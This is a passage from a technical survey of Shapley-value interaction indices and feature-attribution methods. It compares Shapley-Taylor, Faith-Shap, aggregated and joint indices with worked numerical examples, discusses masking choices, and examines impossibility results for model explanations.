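Dividing by t gives x + (t − 1)·y/2 = 1/t, which is the Shapley value, and linearity extends the result to every game. The property therefore gives no basis for choosing among the three.

How much the choice matters depends on the model. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proves that if a model has no interactions among more than k variables, these three methods recover its exact decomposition into effects of sets of up to k variables, because there are no larger interactions to redistribute. Ren and colleagues measured near-zero interactions among many variables in language models, which suggests that the differences may often be small. But Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest predicting income relied on interactions among very many variables, and for such a model the methods can give different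 results.

### Giving the remainder to the largest sets

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) leaves the dividends of sets smaller than k unchanged. It gives each set of size k the average of its discrete derivative over all orders of arrival, measured just before the set's first member arrives. In four of the six orders, a or b arrives first, and the interaction of {a, b} is 4. In the other two, c arrives first, and the interaction is 10. The average is (4 · 4 + 2 · 10)/6 = 6. The chaining index, which measures the derivative when the last member arrives, gives 8.

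For sets of size k, the index has two equivalent formulas:

score of S = (k/n) · Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} Δ_S v(T) / C(n − 1, |T|) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} I(T) / C(|T|, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. These weights differ from the Shapley interaction index's weights, which *TT-FSI* (2026) prints in its formula for the Shapley-Taylor index. For the running example, that formula would give the three pairs scores of 7, 5 and 3. Adding the single-variable scores of 2, 1 and 3 would bring the total to 21, which contradicts the paper's statement that the index is efficient.

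Dhamdhere and colleagues derive the index from linearity, symmetry, the interaction versions of the dummy and efficiency axioms, and a new interaction distribution axiom. In the unanimity game on T, the new axiom gives a score of 0 to every proper subset of T with fewer than k members. If T has fewer than k members, only T can have a non-zero score, and efficiency makes that score 1. If T has k or more members, only its subsets of size k can have non-zero scores, and symmetry makes those scores equal. Linearity then fixes the scores in every other game.

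The name comes from Taylor series, which approximate a function near a point by its derivatives there. If each variable in the running example is visible with probability x, the average output is

g(x) = 6x + 6x² + 6x³

The coefficients are the total dividends of the single variables, the pairs and the full set. For k = 2, the Taylor expansion around x = 0 stops after the term 6x, so the single variables get a total of 6. The remainder at x = 1 is 12, which is the total for the three pairs.

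Baniecki and colleagues interpret the pair scores in another way. They fix one variable, here a, and treat its Shapley value as the output of a new game among the other variables. The Shapley value of a is 2 with b and c masked, 4 with only b added, 3 with only c added, and 7 with both. In the new game, b contributes (2 + 4)/2 = 3 and c contributes (1 + 3)/2 = 2. The value of 7 therefore splits into 2 from a alone, 3 from the presence of b and 2 from the presence of c. By the same calculation, a contributes 3 to the Shapley value of b, and the two contributions between a and b add up to the Shapley-Taylor score of 6 for {a, b}.

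Dhamdhere and colleagues argue against the Shapley interaction index using a model in which each of three variables adds 1 and all three together add a further c. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each variable 1 and each pair c/3. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, so the pairs receive 3c/2 in total for an effect of size c. In their second example, a majority vote among n variables, the output never exceeds 1, but the sum of the Shapley interaction scores over all sets grows in magnitude without limit and alternates in sign as n increases.

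Tsai and colleagues object that the distribution axiom favours the largest sets too strongly. The Shapley-Taylor score of a is 2 for every k above 1, because it depends only on a's effect when all other variables are masked. If a added 100 to the output whenever b was visible, its own score would still be 2. Defenders of the index can reply that the axiom is meant to do this, because an effect that needs two variables belongs to the pair. This reply is weaker for sets of size k, whose scores combine their own dividends with shares of the dividends of all the larger sets.

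Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the index to three models. In a network that scored the sentiment of film reviews, the negation in "won't be disappointed" had an interaction of 0.778, measured as a fraction of the total change in the score. In a sentence about two people who make a "terrific" effort, an interaction of −0.545 weakened the praise. They attribute this to the use of the third person, since reviewers usually write about their own reactions, but they report no test of this. In a random forest for house prices, most of the influential pairs were substitutes. A question-answering network matched the word "percentage" in a question with "percent" in the text. For the sentiment and question-answering models, they picked the most influential words with another attribution method and scored interactions only among those. This saves model runs but could miss words whose interactions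 cancel in their individual scores.

### Correcting the Shapley interaction index

Bordt and von Luxburg keep the Shapley interaction index for sets of the maximum size and adjust the smaller sets until the total is right. They call the results n-Shapley Values, where n is the maximum set size, and other authors use the names n-SII and k-SII. The scores for size k build on those for size k − 1. A set S with fewer than k members has the score

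score_k(S) = score_{k−1}(S) + B_{k−|S|} · Σ SI(S ∪ K)

SI is the Shapley interaction index, and the sum is over all sets K of variables outside S for which S ∪ K has size k. The B's are the Bernoulli numbers, with B₁ = −1/2 and B₂ = 1/6.

For k = 1, the scores are the Shapley values 7, 5 and 6. For k = 2, the pairs get 7, 5 and 3, and the score of a falls by half the sum of its two pairs' scores, to 7 − (7 + 5)/2 = 1. For k = 3, the full set gets 6. Compared with k = 2, each pair's score falls by half of that and each variable's score rises by one sixth of it. The resulting scores, 2, 1, 3, 4, 2, 0 and 6, are the dividends.

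*InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the smaller sets' scores as chosen to satisfy efficiency exactly. Dhamdhere and colleagues had already considered this correction for pairs and found that it could give a variable's own score the wrong sign. In their model with three separate effects of 1 and a joint effect of c, they put the corrected score of each variable at 1 − c/3, which is negative if c exceeds 3. Their formula actually gives

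1 + c/3 − ½ · (c/2 + c/2) = 1 − c/6

so the sign changes only when c exceeds 6. The objection survives the correction. With c = 12, each variable gets −1, although revealing a variable never lowers the output.

The aggregated index also does not satisfy recursion in the form that Tsai and colleagues use, which keeps the same maximum size k on both sides of the equation. Recursion requires the score of {a, b} to equal a's score with b always visible minus a's score with b always masked. Once b is fixed, only a and c remain, so with k = 2 their scores are their dividends. The score of a is 6 with b visible and 2 with b masked, a difference of 4, but the pair's score is 7. The difference does equal the pair's score if a's scores are Shapley values (k = 1), as in the original recursion.

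Recursion and interaction efficiency can both hold. For example, scores of 4, 3 and 5 for the variables and 4, 2 and 0 for the pairs satisfy both. These scores come from a linear and symmetric rule that gives all of I(abc) to single variables and none to pairs, which defeats the purpose of scoring interactions. The two requirements conflict when the single-variable scores are Shapley values, because these already add up to the whole output.

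### Fitting the model's outputs

Tsai and colleagues start from the use that a reader might make of the scores. Someone who sees scores for single variables and pairs may add up those inside a set S to predict the output when only S is visible. Good scores should make these predictions accurate. For n variables, Faith-Shap chooses the scores E(T) that minimise

Σ_{∅ ≠ S ≠ N} μ(S) · ( v(S) − Σ_{T ⊆ S, |T| ≤ k} E(T) )²

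with the weights

μ(S) = (n − 1) / ( C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) )

The predictions must be exact for the fully masked input and the complete input. For k = 1, this is a known way to calculate the Shapley value.

In the running example, all six partly masked inputs have the same weight. The table also includes Faith-Banzhaf, a variant that weights all eight inputs equally and need not match the model's output exactly on any of them.

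| Visible variables | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c | Squared errors, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 | |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 18 | 6 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 7.75 | 4.75 | 17.25 | 4.5 |

Shapley-Taylor predicts the outputs for single variables exactly but is off by 2 on every pair. Faith-Shap is off by 1 on each of the six inputs. It gives b a score of 0, although b alone raises the output by 1, because a lower score for b improves the predictions for {a, b} and {b, c}.

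Tsai and colleagues call a rule a Faith-Interaction index if it minimises a weighted squared error of this kind, with positive weights that are finite for all partly masked inputs. They prove that Faith-Shap is the only such index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the interaction version of the null axiom and interaction efficiency. The Shapley-Taylor and aggregated indices satisfy the same four axioms but do not minimise such an error, so they are not Faith-Interaction indices.

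Faith-Shap can also be written with dividends. For a set S of size s,

E(S) = I(S) + (−1)^{k−s} · (s/(k + s)) · C(k, s) · Σ_{T ⊃ S, |T| > k} [ C(|T| − 1, k) / C(|T| + k − 1, k + s) ] · I(T)

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) uses the same formula to derive exact scores for tree models. For k = 2, an interaction among t ≥ 3 variables adds 6/(t(t + 1)) of its dividend to the score of each pair inside it and subtracts 2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) of its dividend from the score of each of its variables. For t = 3, these fractions are 1/2 and 1/6, which explains the changes of 3 and 1 in the running example.

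Faith-Shap and the aggregated index differ as soon as four variables interact. Suppose again that each variable outside a pair is visible with probability x. The interaction of {a, b} is then 4 + 6x on average, and each method averages this quantity over x differently. A pair's score is the average of x in the unanimity game on three variables and the average of x² in the unanimity game on four.

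| Method | Values of x that count most | Pair score, three variables | Pair score, four variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | Small values | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Aggregated index | All equally | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | Values near 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/10 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | Only 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The last three methods have the same average x, so they give the same scores to the pairs in the running example. They differ in how far x spreads around 1/2, which matters only for interactions among four or more variables.

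The scores are harder to interpret when many variables must be present together. If a model needs all five tokens of "raining cats and dogs" to produce one unit of output, the aggregated index gives each pair 1/4 and each token −3/10. Faith-Shap gives each pair 1/5 and each token −1/5, and Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/10 and each token 0. Under the first two methods, "rain" has a negative score even though revealing it never lowers the output. These scores make less sense as contributions than as parts of a prediction, where the negative token scores offset the credit that the pairs would otherwise add before all five tokens are present.

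The opposite problem occurs with the model that needs any two of three words. Shapley-Taylor gives each word 0 and each pair 1/3. Faith-Shap and the aggregated index give each word 1/3 and each pair 0, as if the words acted independently. Their scores predict the six partly masked outputs better, with a total squared error of 2/3 compared with 4/3 for Shapley-Taylor. But a reader would wrongly conclude from these scores that the model contains no interactions.

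### Two invented games and a test on film reviews

Tsai and colleagues defend Faith-Shap with a game for 11 people. One person alone produces nothing, and a group of s people, for s of 2 or more, produces

s − p · s(s − 1)/2

Each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair loses p because its members may fail to cooperate. Tsai and colleagues therefore argue that a person's score should be near 1 and a pair's near −p. Here are the scores for k = 2. The aggregated index's scores are derived from the Shapley interaction scores that Tsai and colleagues report.

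| Method | Person, p = 0.1 | Pair, p = 0.1 | Person, p = 0.2 | Pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Aggregated index | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 | 1.08 | −0.213 |

The Shapley-Taylor scores for p = 0.2 are all zero. Because symmetry makes all pairs equal, the scores depend only on what one person produces and what all 11 produce together, and both amounts are zero. The scores therefore don't reflect the 3 units that five people produce. This is a serious failure, but the game also suits Faith-Shap unusually well. The game's formula is quadratic except for groups of one, so scores for people and pairs can fit it almost perfectly if that exception is ignored.

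The second game concerns a family business with wind turbines, in which each extra member is meant to bring in more than the one before. Faith-Shap gives each person 1.20 and each pair 0.07, while Shapley-Taylor gives 3 and −0.29. Tsai and colleagues write that only the two Banzhaf-based indices detect the positive interaction, although their table also shows a positive score for Faith-Shap. The negative Shapley-Taylor score also has a real cause. The first turbine is free, so one member alone earns 3 units, but two members together earn only about 1.8 under the given cost rule. Adding members raises earnings only after that drop. In both games, then, whether a pair score should ignore an exception at the smallest group size depends on whether the reader is interested in that exception.

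Tsai and colleagues also counted how many model runs each method needed to estimate the pair scores with an average squared error below 0.001. The table gives the counts for a BERT language model, applied to the first two sentences of a film review with 15 words as variables, and for a tree-based model with 17 variables, applied to a bank's marketing data.

| Method | Film reviews | Bank marketing |
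|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction index | 3,960 | 10,422 |

They estimated Faith-Shap by regression and the others by sampling orders of arrival, so the test compares estimation procedures as well as indices. Sampling orders uses each model run for only a few scores, while regression uses it for all of them. SHAP-IQ, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, also uses each run for all scores, and it works for any of these indices. Its estimates for the Shapley-Taylor and aggregated indices add up to the correct total, but those for Faith-Shap do not. A drawback of regression is that it cannot estimate a few selected scores without estimating the rest.

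In the film reviews, Faith-Shap gave "Never forgot" an interaction of 0.818, although each word alone had a negative score. It gave "only good" an interaction of −0.375 in a sentence about the only good element of a poor film. Both interactions are sensible, but Dhamdhere and colleagues found similar ones with Shapley-Taylor, so such examples give little reason to prefer either method.

### Why Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf stay separate

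Faith-Banzhaf satisfies an extended form of 2-efficiency. When we merge variables i and j, then for any set S of k − 1 other variables, where k is the maximum set size, the score of S together with the merged variable must equal the score of S ∪ {i} plus the score of S ∪ {j}. In the unanimity game on four variables, Faith-Banzhaf gives the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3} a score of 1/4 each. When we merge 1 and 2 into [12], the pair {[12], 3} gets 1/2, which is the sum of those scores. Faith-Shap fails this condition because it gives the two original pairs 3/10 each, for a total of 3/5, but gives the merged pair 1/2.

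Two theorems by Tsai and colleagues show why no best-fit rule can satisfy both 2-efficiency and interaction efficiency. Interaction efficiency holds only if the fully masked and complete inputs have infinite weight, which forces the predictions for those two inputs to be exact. With finite weights, linearity, symmetry and the null condition leave two free parameters in the weights, and 2-efficiency then makes the weights of all 2^n inputs equal. Interaction efficiency fails because these equal, finite weights don't force the two predictions to be exact. In the running example, they leave an error of 0.75 on every input, so Faith-Banzhaf predicts 17.25 instead of 18.

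For k = 1, the conflict is the familiar one between the Shapley and Banzhaf values. For pairs, a rule that doesn't have to be a best fit can satisfy both conditions by giving each pair its Banzhaf interaction index and each variable its Shapley value minus half the sum of the scores of the pairs that contain it. The pair scores then satisfy the merger condition, and all the scores add up to the output. In the unanimity game on four variables, each pair gets 1/4 and each variable gets −1/8. The uniqueness theorem for Faith-Shap implies that no choice of weights makes these scores a best fit.

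All the rules in the next table satisfy linearity, symmetry and the interaction reading of the null axiom. The recursion column uses the same maximum size for a set and its members.

| Index | Interaction efficiency | Recursion | Interaction distribution | Best fit | 2-efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Banzhaf interaction index | no | yes | no | no | yes |
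| Shapley-Taylor | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Aggregated Shapley interaction index | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Faith-Shap | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Faith-Banzhaf | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The aggregated index has the fewest entries marked "yes" after interaction efficiency. Its advantage is that an analyst who already has Shapley interaction scores can calculate it by addition and multiplication, and can change k to see how the scores move from Shapley values to dividends.

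### Letting sets arrive together

Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021), in *Joint Shapley values*, reject the interaction reading of the null axiom and measure what a set contributes as a whole. In the usual account of Shapley values, variables arrive one at a time, but here up to k can arrive together. At each step, every non-empty set of up to k variables that have not yet arrived is equally likely to come next. A set's score is the average amount it adds, counting 0 whenever its members do not arrive together as exactly that set.

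With three variables and k = 2, there are six possible first arrivals, each with probability 1/6. If a comes first, the next arrival is b, c or {b, c}, so each of these sequences has probability 1/18. Variable c arrives last if {a, b} comes first, which has probability 1/6, or if a and b come separately, which has probability 1/18 for each order. The total is 5/18. A set's gain therefore has the weight 1/6, 1/18 or 5/18, depending on whether zero, one or two variables are already present:

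a: (1/6) · 2 + (1/18) · (6 + 4) + (5/18) · 14 = 86/18

{a, b}: (1/6) · 7 + (1/18) · 15 = 36/18

All the scores add up to 18 because the gains in every sequence add up to 18.

For a general k, the score of a set T with at most k members is

score of T = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖T} q(|S|) · ( v(S ∪ T) − v(S) )

The weight q(r) is the probability that a particular set of r variables has arrived by the end of some step, divided by the number of sets that could arrive next. It does not depend on the size of T. The merged-unit value averages the same gains, but with different weights for each size of T.

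Harris and colleagues prove that only this rule satisfies five axioms: linearity, anonymity, interaction efficiency, and joint versions of the null and symmetry axioms. Their null axiom gives 0 to a set that, as a whole, never changes the output. Their symmetry axiom gives two sets the same score, even if their sizes differ, when they add equal amounts to each coalition they can both join and nothing to any other coalition. For sets, unlike single variables, anonymity does not imply symmetry, so both conditions are needed.

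One objection to interaction indices is that they can penalise a set for what its members do separately. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two words is visible, and 0 when both or neither are. Shapley-Taylor gives each word 1 and the pair −2, while the joint Shapley value gives 0 to all three sets. The zeros are a reasonable account of contributions to the output of 0 when both words are visible, but they don't show that revealing either word alone changes the output to 1.

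A less obvious drawback of the joint Shapley value is that, unlike the other three efficient indices, it doesn't recover even a model without interactions. In the earlier model where a always adds 1 and d does nothing, a gets 2/3 and {a, d} gets 1/3 with k = 2. The interaction reading requires the pair's score to be 0, and the group reading requires it to equal a's score, so 1/3 fits neither. The dummy a also gets less than the 1 unit it always adds.

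A simulation by Harris and colleagues shows the same effect. They drew three random variables and calculated scores for k = 3, averaging absolute values over 50 inputs. When the model returned x₁, that variable scored 0.122, but the pairs {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} each scored 0.049, although the model ignored x₂ and x₃. In another test, they set x₂ to 1 − x₁. For the model x₁ + x₂, each variable scored 0.122 and the pair scored 0, because the output was constant. For x₁ − x₂, the pair scored 0.098, because the two variables' effects on the output were now in the same direction.

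A set's score is the probability that it arrives multiplied by the average amount it adds when it does. In the running example, {a, b} arrives as a pair with probability 2/9 and adds 9 on average, so its score is 2. Variable a adds slightly less on average, 8.6, but scores 4.78 because it arrives alone with probability 5/9. A variable that arrives alone also tends to arrive late. Both of the other variables are already present half of the time, compared with a third of the time for the Shapley value. Comparing sets of the same size is therefore safer than comparing a pair with a single variable.

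### Choosing the maximum set size

The maximum set size can easily be mistaken for a property of the method, as a recent criticism of pair scores shows. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that outputs 1 if an odd number of three binary variables equal 1, and 0 otherwise. Masked variables take random values, so the average output stays at 1/2 until all three are visible. The only interaction is among all three variables, and its dividend is 1/2 or −1/2, depending on the input.

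They report pair scores of 0 for Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, and of 1/4 or −1/4 for the Shapley interaction index and the aggregated index with k = 2. They conclude that the first two methods erase the joint effect and that the other two turn it into misleading pair scores. But the first two give pairs a score of 0 only when k is at least 3, and they then assign the full joint effect of 1/2 or −1/2 to the three variables together. With k = 2, Faith-Shap gives the pairs the same 1/4 or −1/4 as the aggregated index, and Shapley-Taylor gives them 1/6 or −1/6. With k = 3, the aggregated index also gives them 0. Only the Shapley interaction index gives pair scores that don't depend on k, because it has no maximum group size.

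Independently of this comparison, Aghilar and colleagues argue more broadly that one signed number cannot separate a variable's own effect from overlap with other variables and from effects that need other variables. They replace it with three numbers per variable, which are the smallest gain the variable ever brings, the gain it brings alone minus that smallest gain, and the largest gain minus the gain it brings alone. They measure gains as reductions in prediction error. In the three-variable model, each variable gets 0, 0 and 1/2.

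In the running example, the same definitions assign the numbers 2, 0 and 12 to a. These add up to 14, the most that a ever adds, and the totals for b and c are both 11. The three totals add up to 36, twice the model's output, so this more detailed description does not satisfy efficiency.

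## What the axioms do and do not say about the model

All the axioms are conditions on the game v, and a model defines a game only after someone has chosen how to mask its variables. For example, the masking determines whether the null axiom gives 0 to a variable that the model never reads.

### One model, two games

Suppose a model reads two variables and returns the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, x₂ is always a copy of x₁, and both are 1 or −1 equally often. For the input (1, 1), two common ways of masking give different games:

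| Visible variables | none | x₁ | x₂ | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional masking: average over the data that match the visible variables | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Baseline masking: set masked variables to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With conditional masking, x₂ determines x₁, so the two variables are interchangeable in v and each gets 1/2, although the model does not use x₂. With baseline masking, x₂ is null and x₁ gets 1. Both results satisfy every axiom. If we merge the two variables, the pair gets 1 with either masking.

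Here the pair is the whole input, so efficiency alone fixes its total. For a harder case, add a third variable x₃ that is also 1 or −1 but unrelated to the other two, and let the model return x₁ · x₃. For the input (1, 1, 1), the Shapley values are:

| Masking | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ and x₂, added | Merged pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Baseline | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

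Conditional masking gives x₃ more because it is the only variable without a substitute. The sum of the members' values therefore depends on the masking, but the merged unit's value does not. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) proves that conditional masking agrees with drawing replacement values at random from the data if all variables are independent. The same argument applies to merged blocks that are independent of one another, however strongly the variables inside a block are correlated. Merging correlated variables is therefore a good way to avoid this ambiguity in a table with a few duplicated columns. It works less well for images, where pixels on either side of a region's border are usually correlated.

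### The axioms restated for the model

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the Shapley axioms hold for v, while readers want them to hold for the model f. The table shows what happens to each axiom when we state it for f.

| Condition on the model | Fixed baseline | Random replacements from the data | Conditional masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variable that the model does not read gets 0 | yes | yes | no |
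| Two variables with equal values and interchangeable roles in f get equal scores | if their baselines are equal | if their distributions match | if their distributions match |
| Scores for f + g are the sums of the scores for f and g | yes | yes | yes, for a fixed list of variables |
| Scores add up to the output minus | the output at the baseline | the average output | the average output |

The second row can fail even for independent variables. Suppose a model adds two variables that are each 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the input. If the first is 2 in 90% of the data and the second in 50%, their scores are 0.1 and 0.5. The second variable scores higher because 2 is rarer for it, and so further from its average.

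The third row differs from Sundararajan and Najmi's account, which lists linearity among the failures of conditional masking. Linearity fails in their example because the list of players changes. One function depends only on y and the other only on x, and Sundararajan and Najmi omit the unused variable from each calculation. If both variables are players throughout, y gets 11.25 for the first function, 2 for the second and 13.25 for their sum, as linearity requires.

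Giving credit to variables that a model does not use can mislead auditors. If a lender's model does not use an applicant's sex, conditional masking may still give sex a large score, and an auditor could conclude that the model uses it. The score would be informative to someone asking whether the lender's decisions reveal the applicant's sex. In a test on data from 442 diabetes patients, Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model that used only three of ten variables. Conditional masking gave the other seven non-zero scores, while baseline masking gave them zero.

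Conditional masking also requires data points that match the visible values, and with continuous variables the input itself may be the only one. The output then reaches its final value as soon as any one variable is visible, so all variables get equal scores whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data had this effect. The six blood measurements in the data would then get 6/10 of the total as a group if their scores were summed and 1/5 if they were merged into one unit, and both fractions come only from counting players. Treating nearby values as matches avoids these uninformative scores, but the results then depend on how close values must be to count as a match.

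A baseline has its own drawbacks, because someone has to choose it and mixing it with the input can produce unrealistic cases, such as a photograph with scattered black pixels. The choice can also be useful. To explain a refused loan, for example, we can set the baseline equal to the applicant's own values for age and other variables the applicant cannot change, so that only the changeable ones receive attribution.

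Even with a fixed baseline, the axioms don't determine a unique method when inputs are continuous, because a method can also use the model's behaviour between the baseline and the input. Integrated Gradients, for example, moves all variables together along a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up each variable's effect along that line. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³ with a baseline of 0 and the input (5, 1), the Shapley values are 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. Both methods satisfy efficiency, linearity, symmetry and the null condition for this function. Sundararajan and Najmi need further axioms to single out either method. They also give the Shapley values for the minimum of the two variables at the same input as 2.5 and −1.5. The correct values are 1/2 each, since the minimum stays at 0 until both variables have changed.

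### Behaviour near the input

People often use attributions to predict how a model's output would change if an input changed a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers every method that is complete (the paper's word for efficient) and linear in a weak sense. This weak linearity requires that if a model is a sum of single-variable functions, each variable's score depends only on its own function.

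A model with one variable shows the idea. Let the input be 0 and the baseline 1, and consider two continuous functions made of straight lines:

| x | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Second model | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −1 |

Near the input, the first model rises and the second falls. But both output −1 at the baseline and 0 at the input, so efficiency gives the variable a score of 1 in both. By linearity, we can extend the construction to many variables by adding up one such function for each.

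Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour. Specificity is the test's lowest probability of accepting the first kind when it is present, and sensitivity is its lowest probability of rejecting the first kind when the second is present. For any such test,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Guessing by coin flip already achieves a value of 1. The theorem assumes that the baseline, or at least some of the baseline data, lies outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to include functions like the two above. Neural networks with the common ReLU activation usually meet the second assumption. The proof covers SHAP with random replacements and Integrated Gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional masking but do not prove it.

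They also prove a version for groups, in which the scores of all the members together don't determine how the model responds to small changes in them. The two models in the example define the same game because masking removes the information that distinguishes them. Every rule that uses only v therefore gives them the same scores, whatever axioms it satisfies. This includes merged-unit values, interaction indices and even the Banzhaf value, which isn't efficient.

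Bilodeau and colleagues also offer experiments and a result about averages, in response to the objection that a worst case over all possible models is weak evidence about trained ones. For models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they state that the score at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time if the baseline average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1. Their proof omits the baseline average of x, so it works only if that average is 0. With n = 2, the signs differ for 31% of models when the baselines are 0.8 and −0.8, but for only about 2% when 0.8 is the only baseline.

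The experiments are stronger evidence. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores could be used to tell if raising a variable raises the output and if the output is unusually sensitive to that variable. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simple gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image tests changed single pixels, which rarely matter on their own, so they provide little evidence about values for regions.

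A second reply is that Shapley values are meant for a different question: how the output at the baseline became the output at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues largely accept this, since their main advice is to define the task before choosing a method. To find out whether a model reacts to small changes, we can make the changes and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs detect a 1% reaction to a 5% change in ten pixels with over 90% probability, provided the model's output cannot change too steeply. For a single variable, their formula gives about five runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the size of the group, so direct testing is practical for one variable but not for a large region.

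### Predicting masked outputs with one score per variable

Attributions could instead serve to predict the outputs on masked copies, which v does contain. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure how well they do this. They give each group G a score α_G and define the insertion error on a set S of visible variables as

| v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{G ⊆ S} α_G |

If every group is a single variable, the sum contains the scores of the visible variables. The total error is the sum of these errors over all sets S. In the running example, the scores 4, 1 and 3 for a, b and c give the lowest possible total error, 14, but they add up to only 8, too little to satisfy efficiency. The Shapley values satisfy efficiency and have a total error of 30.

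You et al. prove a lower bound on the error of single-variable scores for models that add two products with some variables in common. The smallest case is ab + bc, where every variable equals 1 in the input and 0 when masked. The best scores for a, b and c are 0, 1 and 0. Their total error is 2, because they are off by 1 when only b is unmasked and by 1 when all three variables are. If we instead score the groups {a, b} and {b, c} and give each 1, the error is 0.

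They prove that at most m groups are needed for zero error on a polynomial with m terms. The right scores are the dividends, since a group counts here only when all its members are visible. But the groups have to overlap. In the example, b belongs to both groups, and every partition of a, b and c into blocks leaves an error of at least 2. So cutting an image into separate regions doesn't avoid the bound in general.

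The bound has a narrower meaning than You et al. give it. The proof concerns variables that interact, not correlated variables as they say, and it counts all masked inputs equally, whatever the data look like. Their definition lets the coefficient of each term depend on the whole input, so a model with one term per variable can match any output, including the simple polynomials they conclude it cannot represent. The failure is in predicting masked outputs with scores fixed at the original input. They calculate that the smallest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of variables, but so does the number of masked copies, so the average error per copy need not grow.

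The Sum-of-Parts method builds the groups into the model. One trained component selects up to 20 overlapping groups, each with a fifth of the variables, and an existing network then runs on each group alone. A second component gives the groups weights, and the final output is the weighted sum of the network's outputs. The group scores therefore add up to the output of this new model, not that of the existing network. The components that choose and weight the groups use the whole input, so a variable outside a group can still affect that group's score.

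### Models that agree on all the data

Duplicated variables cause another difficulty, because two equally accurate models can use different copies. If one model relies more on x₁ and the other relies more on x₂, a faithful ranking has to change between the models, which a stable ranking cannot do. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concludes that no ranking of correlated variables can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that the ranking puts one variable of each pair ahead of the other. The paper reports that a proof checker verified the theorem.

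When x₂ is a copy of x₁, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ show a trade-off between faithfulness, stability and detail. Baseline masking gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 1 for the second, which is faithful but unstable. Conditional masking gives each variable 1/2 for both models, which is stable but doesn't rank the variables or show which one the model uses. Merging the variables into one group gives the group a score of 1 for both models, which is also stable but measures only the pair's joint contribution.

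### Whether explanations should be additive and efficient

Efficiency is easiest to defend when there is a real total to divide. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) describe a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is the product of the amount, the price and the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. If the firm multiplied each change by the final values of the other two factors, it would attribute 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. These add up to 130.5, more than the actual increase, so they are useless for setting the departments' bonuses. The Shapley values are about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

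The case for efficiency is weaker for explanations than for cooperative games, because no one has to be paid a share of a prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi include efficiency in the problem itself, which they define as dividing responsibility for the whole difference in output. Bilodeau and colleagues object that a meaningful total does not make the separate scores useful for predicting what would happen if an input changed. The two positions are compatible, because efficiency is a reasonable requirement for explaining where an output came from even though it is irrelevant to advice on what to change.

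Sun and Sundararajan give the two main defences of additivity. They point out that if a system consists of separate processes whose results add up, we can explain each process by itself and add the explanations. They also argue that any attribution replaces a complicated function with a sum, so it should at least preserve the sums already in the function. Frye, Rowat and Feige, who relax symmetry in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), also value the axioms for the control they give over an explanation, including simple calculations for ensembles.

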